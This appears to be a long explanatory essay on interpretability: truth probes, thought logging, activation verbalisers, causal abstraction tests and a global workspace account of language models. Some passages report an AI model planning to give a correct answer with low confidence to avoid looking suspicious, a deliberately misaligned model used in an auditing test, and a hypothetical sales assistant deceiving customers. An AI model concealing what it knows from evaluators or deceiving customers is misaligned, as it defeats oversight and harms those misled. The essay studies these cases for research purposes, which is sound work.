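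Accuracy is a condition because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model does well. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, where other properties coincide with truth. A probe could be detecting whether most Westerners believe a claim, or whether the claim is easy to verify online. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so the probe's readings for those two claims should be opposites. However, the beliefs a model attributes to most Westerners could be coherent too.

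Uniformity is partly for the researcher's benefit. If a model tracked truth in a different way for every subject, Herrmann and Levinstein would accept that it has beliefs in some sense, but not that it has a single internal representation of truth. Use is the hardest condition to test because behaviour depends on goals as well as beliefs, so a liar and an honest speaker can say different things while relying on the same true beliefs.

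### Truth directions

The best candidates for an internal state that is about something are truth directions, along which a model's activations for true and false statements differ. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on the activations for statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and achieved high accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the data contained no negations. When they tested the probes on sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, where guessing would give about 50%. Training the probes on some other negated sentences didn't solve the problem.

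Later work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues suggests an explanation. Friedman and Duede report that they found two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one that also depends on whether the sentence is negated. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out a constant and everything unrelated to truth, the activations are roughly

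h = τg + τpq

where g is the general direction and q the one that depends on negation. For affirmative sentences this is τ(g + q), so a probe trained only on those will naturally read along g + q. For negated sentences the activations are τ(g − q), and the probe's score is

τ(g − q) · (g + q) = τ(‖g‖² − ‖q‖²)

If g and q are equally long, the score is zero, and the probe does no better than chance. If q is longer, the probe gets most negated sentences wrong. The researchers could not have detected this problem from the affirmative data. Training on both affirmative and negated sentences allows a probe to isolate g.

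The failure under negation discredited the early probes, but it didn't show that models lack a representation of truth. According to Friedman and Duede, later studies, including one by Bao and colleagues in 2025, suggest that many of the early problems can be overcome. They also cite Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who argue that large enough models have a clear linear structure for truth, and that changing it makes a model treat true statements as false. This is evidence of accuracy and some uniformity. But Marks and Tegmark also found cases where the truth direction differed between affirmative and negated statements about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as weak evidence against uniformity. Probes for more complex combinations of statements also worked better at later layers.

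The evidence for use is the weakest. Marks and Tegmark's interventions changed models' answers on a narrow task, judging whether statements were true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a broader test. A model knows that umbrellas keep people dry, and a user asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If shifting the model's representation of that fact towards "false" makes it recommend the newspaper, the truth direction influences practical advice as well as true-or-false answers. Friedman and Duede wrote in May 2026 that there was still no consensus on whether transformers have beliefs.

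Friedman and Duede add that probes can't easily distinguish believing something from accepting it. A lawyer may accept for a trial that her client is innocent, and plan accordingly, without believing it. Similarly, the car dealer's instructions might tell the assistant to treat every car as accident-free. The resulting state could be coherent, apply to many cars and shape every reply, so it could look very much like a belief. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances, because belief should respond to evidence, while acceptance can change with the stakes. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers need to study behaviour in many contexts. This is a good objection to relying on one dataset, but probes can also help answer it, since researchers can compare probe readings as the evidence and the stakes change.

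Even with a perfect truth direction, the engineer can find out whether the model treats "the car was in an accident" as true only by giving it that sentence, or another that expresses the same claim. The reading then shows how the model treats the claim when given it, but the model may not have processed the claim at all while writing the reply.

### What a list of features leaves out

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers calls for researchers to describe AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that the car is damaged or wanting the customer to buy it. Each attitude combines a relation, such as believing or wanting, with a proposition. His main proposal is a thought logging system, which would take the facts about an AI's computation, and perhaps its environment, and keep a running list of as many of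 the AI's attitudes as possible.

Suppose the active features for the used-car reply are "seller", "customer", "accident" and "deception". The same list fits all of these:

- The assistant believes that the seller is deceiving the customer.
- The assistant believes that the customer is deceiving the seller.
- The assistant intends to deceive the customer about the accident.
- The assistant wants to avoid deceiving the customer about the accident.

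The list of active features doesn't specify who does what to whom, or what attitude the model has toward it. Recording where each feature is active would help with the first problem. If a feature for "the one who deceives" is active at the word "seller" and one for "the one deceived" is active at "customer", together they identify the roles. The attitude is harder to identify, because a model has to be able to represent "the customer wants a discount" without wanting one itself.

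Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from ones that are only available, which roughly matches the distinction between what is in the activations and what is stored in the weights. He discusses extensions such as mechanism logging, which would also record the internal mechanism behind each attitude where possible. The mechanism matters because two networks could both believe "the car is safe or the notes are wrong" for different reasons. One might have stored the whole sentence, while the other inferred it from "the notes are wrong". Without the mechanisms, their logs would match, but the networks would respond differently to evidence that the notes are right.

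There may also be no single correct log. The assistant's reply fits equally well with a belief that the car is undamaged and a wish to be honest, or with a belief that it is damaged and a wish to sell it. On interpretivist theories, a system has whatever attitudes best make sense of its behaviour. If several sets of attitudes do this equally well, no further fact determines which set the log should record, unless the theory adds constraints such as ideal rationality. If attitudes are instead internal states, examining the system's internals might settle which ones it has. Chalmers calls the programme highly non-trivial and notes that we have nothing like a complete thought log even for people.

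### Turning activations into sentences

Activation verbalisers are the nearest thing to thought logging so far. They are language models that take another model's activations as input and describe them in ordinary sentences. Researchers can train a verbaliser by rewarding answers they can check, such as what text the other model was processing or what hidden instructions it had, but this works only for questions with known answers.

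Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, avoid the need for known answers in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their method has the same basic shape as a sparse autoencoder, with a piece of text in place of the list of active atoms:

1. The verbaliser turns an activation h from the residual stream into a description.
2. A second language model, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces ĥ, an estimate of h.
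3. Reinforcement learning trains both models to bring ĥ closer to h.

Although the training rewards only reconstruction, the researchers report that the descriptions read as plausible interpretations and become more informative as training continues.

Good reconstruction shows that a description carries information about the activation, but not that every sentence in it is true. The verbaliser could infer the prompt and repeat it, and the reconstructor, also a language model, could estimate the activations such a prompt would produce. The two models could also come to use some phrases as a private code. And a false remark, such as "the model suspects a test", might remain in the description because it hardly affects the reconstruction.

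Researchers can check each possibility. They can compare the verbaliser with a model that is given only the prompt and predicts how another model would interpret it. They can delete or reverse one claim and redo the reconstruction of the activation; if the result is no worse, the reconstruction doesn't support that claim. They can also change "the customer is asking about accidents" to "the customer is asking about mileage", put the new reconstruction into the original model, and see whether that model replies about mileage. This tests whether the words have their ordinary meaning, since changing them would probably not produce the right reply if they were a private code.

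Researchers can also test the method by planting something for it to find. In one auditing test, software agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with the autoencoders did better than the baselines, and could succeed even without access to the misaligned model's training data. This is good evidence that the descriptions are useful overall, but a source can help an investigator and still often be wrong about details.

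In Anthropic's testing of its Claude Mythos Preview model, the model came across the answer to a problem by accident. A verbaliser described the model as planning to give the right answer with low confidence, because high confidence would look suspicious. This description is appealing because it gives a plan and a reason for it, which no list of features would supply. The model did then give the right answer with low confidence, which supports the description of the plan. It is weaker evidence for the reason, because the verbaliser might have filled in a likely motive.

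### Knowledge and goals without a feature

Verbalisers, truth probes and feature lists are all meant to find something in the activations that stands for a belief or a goal. They would miss tacit knowledge, which Smith, following Dennett, used to argue against complete lists of features. For example, a network that always moves knights correctly may have no stored rule, only circuits and shortcuts that together produce legal moves.

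The reasons for a decision can be tacit too, as Smith shows with tree search. AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it chooses move A over move B because, many moves ahead, A leads to positions that the network rates higher. Researchers could read the network's evaluation of a single position from its activations. But the reason for choosing A is spread over the whole search, and there may be no internal state that represents it. Smith allows that some variable probably records the decision itself. He would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights, so the example shows what is possible without suggesting that chat models work this way.

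The same could be true of goals. Smith compares them to biological fitness. Many animals, and even bacteria, behave as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, though nothing inside them represents that goal. Similarly, developers might reward an AI sales assistant for completed purchases, and it might learn habits that increase sales, such as praising a car early, answering questions about faults briefly and mentioning other interested buyers. An engineer could search every layer for a representation of the goal of maximising sales and find none, even though the assistant pursues sales quite effectively. Dennett would call it reasonable to describe such a system as having the goal if that description predicts its behaviour well.

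Representationalists disagree. As Friedman and Duede describe the view, it requires an internal state that carries information, has content that can be true or false (or, for a desire, satisfied or not), and plays the right causal role. On this view, a bacterium only behaves as if it had a goal, and the sales assistant may have only habits. Representationalists can add that, to find a new way to the same end when the old one fails, a system has to compare possible results with that end, and it is hard to see how it could do this without some state that stands for the end. The flexible systems that people worry about most would then be the most likely to have a goal that researchers can find.

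There is some evidence that models sometimes represent the task they are to do in a compact form. Friedman and Duede discuss function vectors, which researchers build from the outputs of a few attention heads while a model works out a task from examples. Adding the vector to another forward pass can make the model perform the task without the examples. This doesn't show that a long-term aim would take the same form, or that every aim does.

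The practical argument also has a gap, because a system may be able to act flexibly without representing its goal. A large enough collection of habits can handle many new situations, and a search can compare results using many small evaluations, none of which represents the final goal. How flexible such systems can be is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between models.

The engineer could prevent the sales assistant from using its usual tactics of mentioning other buyers and avoiding questions about faults. If it then starts to offer misleading discounts that it never used in training, habits alone become a less likely explanation, and searching for an internal goal becomes more worthwhile. If it stops pushing sales, habits are the better explanation. Those habits could still have misled every earlier customer, even if no feature for deception or sales was ever active.

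## When a network can be said to follow a high-level algorithm

The engineer's fourth assumption about the used-car reply was that the deception feature helps to produce it. An intervention can show that a unit affects the output, but not what its role is. A gear in a watch affects the hands, but saying that it drives the minute hand also describes how it fits in with the other gears. Similarly, "the model decided to deceive the customer" implies an account of the whole computation, in which the model inferred from the notes that the car was damaged, some part of the computation determined whether to admit it, and the wording depended on both. An account like this, with a few variables and rules, is a high-level model.

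### Marr's three levels

Cognitive scientists have long asked what makes a description like this true of a brain. Many start from David Marr, a neuroscientist who proposed in 1982 that people can study any information-processing system at three levels. His examples included a cash register:

- The **computational** level covers which problem the system solves and what the right solution is. A cash register adds prices, so the total shouldn't depend on the order of the items.
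- The **algorithmic** level covers how the system represents things and what steps it takes. One register might add decimal digits from right to left and carry, while another works in binary.
- The **implementation** level covers what physically carries out the steps, such as gears or transistors.

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, use the levels to guide research methods. At the computational level, researchers can start from the training objective, which they know exactly because developers chose it. Language models learn to predict text, so they should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if likelihood has nothing to do with the task. Experiments from 2024 on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, support this. When the model counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17%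 if it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. Someone who assumed the model was simply counting would not have expected this gap.

Ku and colleagues recommend studying the algorithmic level with methods from psychology, such as looking for patterns in a model's errors. Patching and sparse autoencoders belong to the implementation level.

Researchers disagree about whether Marr's levels can be kept apart in a neural network. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, holds that they are distinct, and that researchers understand the top and bottom levels of language models well but not the middle one. In his view, a complete catalogue of circuits would not be a theory of the model, just as a parts list is not a theory of an engine. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, calls Marr's scheme a "leaky abstraction" for these models, because researchers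 usually have to choose where one level ends and the next begins, and argue for that choice.

The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is an example of the difficulty. The network stores the count on a twisting curve, and the shape of the curve probably affects which counts it confuses. If so, describing the algorithm as keeping a count and comparing it with the line width, and treating the curve as only a storage detail, would predict the wrong errors.

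Angelou seems right about the boundary, but researchers can make a definite claim without drawing it. They can choose some variables, state the rules that connect them, and check whether the network behaves as those rules predict.

### Swapping one value at a time

The check has to be strict, because a description can match a system too easily. Philosophers once proposed that a physical system runs an algorithm if someone can map its states onto the algorithm's states in the right order. Critics replied that, by this standard, almost anything runs almost any algorithm. Suppose someone labels the state of a bucket of water at noon "x = 1, y = 2, z = 3", its state a second later "x + y = 3", and its next state "the answer is 6". The labels match one run of an adding program, but they don't specify what the bucket would have done if y had been 5.

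Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, add the missing requirement. The algorithm also has to match the system when someone intervenes on it. Let i be an intervention on the network, ω(i) the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ a translation from the network's states into the algorithm's. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

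τ(network run with i) = algorithm run with ω(i)

for every intervention that the translation covers. Changing the network and then translating must give the same result as making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

The usual test is an interchange intervention, which is a form of patching. The researcher sets a variable to the value it would have had on another input. Suppose the claim is that a network adds x and y to get S, and then adds z. The base input is (1, 2, 3), so the network normally outputs 6. For the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9. The researcher copies the activations that supposedly hold S from the source run into the base run. If the claim is right, the network should now output 9 + 3 = 12.

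An output of 12 doesn't prove the claim. If the network adds y and z first, and the copied activations hold that sum, the output is 1 + 11, which is also 12. A different source input separates the two:

| What the copied activations hold | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | 12 | 7 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 10 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

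Researchers therefore run many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the output the algorithm predicts. If 870 of 1,000 swaps do, the accuracy is 87%. For a task with two possible answers, guessing gives about 50%.

The accuracy is an average, so it is weaker evidence about any single input. Joshi and colleagues distinguish the claim that an intervention changes behaviour across a set of prompts from the claim that it would have changed the outcome for one particular prompt, which needs stronger evidence. The engineer's question about the used car concerns one particular prompt.

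A variable in the algorithm doesn't have to be a single neuron. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that receives four numbers and checks whether the first two are equal, whether the last two are equal, and whether those two results agree. For the first pair, it has two neurons:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Both neurons are zero if the numbers are equal, and exactly one is positive if they differ. The variable "the first pair is equal" therefore corresponds to the two neurons having the same value. A researcher who looked at only one neuron could find it at zero even when the numbers differ.

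In larger networks, researchers usually search for the variable automatically. Distributed alignment search transforms the activations with an invertible function called an alignment map, swaps a few of the resulting numbers, and transforms everything back. Training then adjusts the map so that as many swaps as possible give the predicted output. The map is usually a rotation, which suits a network that stores the variable along a few directions. But training improves the same score that researchers later use as evidence, so a very flexible map could score well even if the network doesn't follow the algorithm.

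### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas and then find its capital, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues examined this with the same kind of replacement network as in the rhyme experiment. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) describes how to use such a network to draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each feature contributed to others on one prompt. In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas contribute to features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features for capitals, then contribute to features that promote the word "Austin".

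The graph describes the replacement, so the researchers tested it by intervening on the original model:

- Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. The model then named capitals of other states.
- Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model continue with something other than a capital.
- Suppressing the Texas features and adding California features, taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, made the model answer "Sacramento".

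The last test is close to an interchange intervention on a variable for the state, but the researchers pushed the suppressed features below zero instead of copying their values from the Oakland run. They sometimes had to add the new features more strongly when they tried places outside the United States. They demonstrated only a few swaps and didn't report accuracy over many prompts, though the later experiment with "spider" and "ant" did measure accuracy on similar two-step prompts.

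This is good evidence that Haiku works out the state and uses it. But Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut alongside the two steps, so a high-level model with only the route through Texas would be incomplete. Anyone who asks whether Haiku reasoned or remembered is mistaken in assuming that it did only one.

The graph is also incomplete. It takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so it can't show why attention moved information about Dallas to the end of the prompt. Nobody can interpret its "error nodes", which represent whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce.

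### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Children learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down 5, carrying the 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1. Haiku uses two parallel paths. One estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is near 92. The other looks up the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

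When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the school method, including the carried 1. They also traced the "95" in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. They think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a different process. A model's description of its own method is therefore weak evidence of how it reached an answer. The description can also be false without any intention to deceive, so a false statement is not necessarily a sign of a deception feature.

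The look-up feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no sums. In a table of astronomical measurements, one period begins at minute 6 and earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicts that this one will end at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicts the year 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced the features for 6 and 9 with features for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

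The citation is stronger evidence for the account than another sum would have been. The researchers developed the account from prompts such as "36+59=", and it correctly predicted what an intervention would do in a very different kind of text.

### Heuristics and algorithms

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of narrow rules. For example, one neuron in layer 30 promotes tokens such as "5", "005" and "05". The paper classifies it under two heuristics, one for results that fit a digit pattern and one for results between 4 and 6. A neuron of this kind could not add two numbers by itself.

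Later work found more organisation. In Haiku, some features handle the size of the sum and others its last digit. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that language models use trigonometry to add. These studies used different models, so their findings needn't conflict.

Heuristics and algorithms are also less distinct than they sound, because a procedure can be made of heuristics, as in "estimate the size, look up the last digit and combine them." It is more useful to ask whether a short description predicts what happens when someone swaps values inside the network. If the only accurate description needs a separate rule for each of a thousand neurons, people learn little from it that they could not learn by running the network.

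### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 7 is 3. Researchers have studied it more thoroughly than almost any other task, because small networks learn it and people can examine every weight. Even so, researchers have several times changed their account of how networks do it, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes.

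Neel Nanda and colleagues first examined small transformers and concluded that the models place the numbers on circles and add their angles. For example, to add 8 and 7 on a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. The angles add up to 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, so the answer is 3. Ablation experiments supported this account, which became known as the clock.

Other researchers extended the idea from adding numbers to combining permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. A later team examined networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and found a different mechanism, based on cosets. A coset is a set of elements that are equivalent in a certain respect, such as all the numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 3.

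For modular addition itself, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found a second mechanism, called the pizza. A pizza network averages the positions of the two numbers on the circle. With p numbers on the circle, the midpoint between a and b is

cos(π(a − b)/p) × (cos(π(a + b)/p), sin(π(a + b)/p))

The part in the long brackets depends only on the sum. All pairs with the same answer therefore have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, like a cut across a pizza. The first factor depends on how far apart the numbers are. On the 12-hour clock, 2 and 8 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and gives no information about the answer. For such pairs, the network has to rely on other circles on which the numbers are arranged differently.

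Changing the training settings could produce either mechanism, and some networks contained both. Networks seemed to have no common way of doing even this simple task.

McCracken and colleagues argue that they do have one, at a more abstract level. They call it the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, after a theorem for identifying a number from its remainders. For example, the sum 8 + 7 = 15 has remainder 0 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 4. The numbers from 0 to 11 that match the first remainder are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and those that match the second are 3, 7 and 11. Only 3 matches both.

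Networks do something similar even when the clock has a prime number of hours, so that it doesn't divide evenly into cosets. Each neuron responds to an approximate coset, a set of numbers separated by a fixed step, and different groups of neurons have different steps. The combined score for a possible answer k on a clock with n hours is roughly

score(k) = Σ cos(2πf(k − a − b)/n)

with one term for each frequency f that the network uses. At the right answer, every cosine is 1. On a 13-hour clock with f = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.89, so a little noise could cause a mistake. If the network also uses f = 5, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer only 0.69.

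McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a clear gap grows only logarithmically with n, assuming each neuron follows a single-frequency wave. They find both this growth and approximate cosets in transformers and simpler networks with up to four layers.

They compare their result to breadth-first search, a standard procedure for exploring a graph. A program that uses a linked list and one that uses a queue can both follow this abstract algorithm, even though their code differs. Similarly, a clock network and a pizza network follow the same algorithm when described abstractly, but different algorithms when described in more detail.

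The more abstract description applies to more networks, but it predicts less about each of them. It doesn't imply, for example, that a pizza circle is useless for pairs of numbers opposite each other on it. The earlier researchers were largely right about the mechanisms they found, but wrong to conclude from their differences that the networks had nothing in common.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

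The accounts of modular addition turned out to be compatible, but this isn't always so. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many incompatible explanations can pass the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A program can do this in several ways, including these two:

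1. (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
2. (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The network was small enough to search exhaustively. The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85. On average, each circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways, giving 45,543 explanations in total.

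They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and using interchange interventions to look for its variables. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 ways of matching the variables to neurons with 100% accuracy, including some for each algorithm. A researcher who had tried only one would have found perfect evidence for it.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates.

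These networks differ greatly from a chat model. They have only two inputs, each 0 or 1 apart from some noise, and the explanations could use only binary variables. With so few inputs, many intermediate steps have the same effects. A language model handles far more varied inputs, and the result for several gates suggests that this would rule out some explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models may differ, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear has to show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

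Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

### When the map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result about alignment maps. If the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. The proof needs five assumptions:

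1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough room to place the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues consider these reasonable for language models, though they note that the second and third can fail.

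The example with x, y and z illustrates why the result holds. By the second assumption, the activations for (1, 2, 3) occur for no other input, so a flexible enough map can identify the input from them, compute that S is 3, and put 3 in the place reserved for S. The researcher changes this 3 to 9. By the third assumption, some activations make the network output 12, and the map can convert the altered numbers back into those activations. The test succeeds even if the network never added x and y, because the map did the addition.

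The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. They gave Pythia language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second.

Only the two larger of the four model sizes learned this task. But with flexible non-linear maps, the accuracy was 100% for models of every size with random weights. These models can't do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes the model can do the task. A perfect score with such a map is therefore no evidence that a trained model follows the algorithm.

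### Simpler maps and new inputs

One reply is to allow only simple maps, and some evidence supports this. When Sutter and colleagues used rotations on their largest model, accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task and was close to perfect only at the end, as expected if the test measures something the model learned. But they say they can't formally justify the intuition behind this restriction. The simple maps also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so even these maps may have learned part of the task.

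But restricting the map builds the linear representation hypothesis into the test, so a variable that the network stores nonlinearly will seem to be missing.

Linear maps aren't always safe either. According to *Parasite Features* (2026), they can connect causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable in the proposed algorithm. In one of its experiments, the gender of a sentence's subject came to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map, but adding another linear transformation made such false pathways more likely. Limiting the map also can't remove all the explanations that Méloux and colleagues found, because they matched variables directly to groups of neurons.

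A second reply is to require that the map also work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned how to handle particular names rather than a variable that the model uses for names in general. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that the question of which maps to allow is best studied together with generalisation and prediction.

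This requirement is harder to satisfy by accident than a limit on the map, but its strength depends on how new the inputs are. The same flexible maps did work on unseen sentences when the names were familiar, so researchers who tested only those sentences would have concluded that the maps generalised. An untrained network is a useful control, because if the method finds the algorithm there too, its success on the trained network is little evidence that the trained network follows the algorithm.

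Several explanations may remain even after all these tests. Joshi and colleagues say that evidence picks out a class of explanations that we can't distinguish with the available experiments. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which we can't distinguish by looking at them or weighing them but can with a magnet. Sometimes we may not need to distinguish the remaining explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that refer to different things and make identical predictions.

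In the used-car example, suppose the engineer copies certain activations from a run with a candid assistant, and this makes the assistant admit the accident. Two algorithms would explain this. In the first, one variable records whether the car was in an accident and another determines whether the assistant is candid about it. The engineer has copied the candor variable. In the second algorithm, a single variable determines whether the assistant writes that the car was in an accident, and the engineer has copied that variable.

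To tell these two possibilities apart, the engineer can copy the same activations into a run about a car with a clean record. If the activations hold a variable for candour, the assistant should still say that the car has had no accidents. If they hold an instruction to mention an accident, it should invent one. The engineer can also try a car whose notes reveal a false mileage. If the copied activations make the assistant admit that too, the case for a general variable for candour becomes much stronger.

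## A shared workspace as a high-level account of the model

High-level accounts of a language model usually describe one task, such as adding two numbers or finding a state capital. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) proposes one that covers much of what Anthropic's models do. On this account, a model can report a small set of its representations, bring them to mind on request and reason with them, while most of its processing happens outside this set and runs automatically. If this is right, some vague questions become clearer. For example, "Is the model thinking of a spider?" could mean "Is the representation of 'spider' in this set now?"

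The idea comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In this theory, the brain consists of many specialised processors, for tasks such as seeing, parsing sentences and moving, which work in parallel and mostly in isolation. They share a workspace that holds very little at a time and broadcasts its contents to all of them, so a person can describe those contents, remember them or combine them with something else. For example, an experienced driver changes gear without attending to it, but if she notices an odd noise from the engine, she can mention it, wonder what caused it and decide to visit a garage. Although this is a theory of consciousness, the Anthropic researchers borrow only its account of access to information and take no position on whether their models experience anything.

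### The Jacobian lens

Psychologists usually test whether people have access to information by asking them to report it, so the researchers looked for activations that make a model more likely to output particular words.

An older tool for this is the logit lens. It takes the residual stream h at a middle layer and applies the network's last step to it at once, as if the remaining layers added nothing:

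logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the rescaling that comes before it. The logit lens works well near the end of the network, but it often returns gibberish at earlier layers because they encode things differently.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first estimates what the remaining layers would do. Suppose someone adds a small vector δ to the stream at layer ℓ and position t. If δ is small enough, the final stream at the same or a later position t′ changes by approximately

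J δ, where J = ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

J is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of each number in the stream at layer ℓ on each number in the final stream. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text, over positions t, and over the current and all later positions t′. With J̄ for this average, the lens is

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J̄ h))

It scores every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens are the readout. Replacing J̄ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

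Averaging over many prompts keeps what an activation generally disposes the model to say and removes nearly all of the effects it has in only one context. In the prompt about the animal that spins webs, a small push towards "spider" might raise the score for "8" by 2 and the score for "spider" by 0.5. If the same push raises "spider" by 0.5 in the other 999 prompts and doesn't change "8", the averages are 0.5 for "spider" and 0.002 for "8".

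Including later positions matters too. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and other outside experts assess the work at Anthropic's invitation. One of them, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Models look up facts about Jordan as soon as they reach his name, before the text shows which fact it will require. The logit lens may miss "basketball" there because it is unlikely to be the very next word, though it becomes likely a little later.

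*J-Space* (2026), an article published on the AI platform Hugging Face, shows the difference on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" is the top word from layer 22 to 24.

### What counts as being in the J-space

The J-lens gives one direction per vocabulary token at each layer, called a J-lens vector. A model with the dimensions of MiniMax-M2 would have 200,064 of these vectors at each layer, in a space of 3,072 dimensions. With so many vectors, one could build almost any activation from them in many different ways, so "built from J-lens vectors" would describe almost every activation in the network.

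The researchers therefore limit the number of vectors. They define the J-space as the set of activations that are a sum of at most k J-lens vectors, each multiplied by a nonnegative number. They normally set k to 25 or less. For any activation, the nearest point in this set is its J-space component, and the remainder is its non-J-space component.

The three directions for Spanish, cooking and football, which lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, show how much the J-space depends on k. If k is 1, the J-space consists of three rays from the centre. The activation (1, ½) is closest to the Spanish ray, so its J-space component is (1, 0) and the remainder is (0, ½). If k is 2, combinations of neighbouring vectors cover the whole plane, so no activation has a remainder.

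To choose k, the researchers added J-lens vectors one at a time until the next one improved the reconstruction of an activation less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically happened after about 25 vectors. The J-space component then accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions explained. The researchers still call the choice of k somewhat arbitrary.

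The J-space also seems to matter only in some layers. With layers numbered from 0 (the first) to 100 (the last), readouts are mostly noise up to about layer 38. From there to about layer 92, they contain abstract words that often stay for many tokens. After that, they mostly show the next token. The researchers note that the J-lens may fail to detect what is present in the early layers.

### Reporting a thought

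In the first of five tests, which concerned report, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the readout just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors in the stream, the model answered "Rugby". They got similar results across 14 categories.

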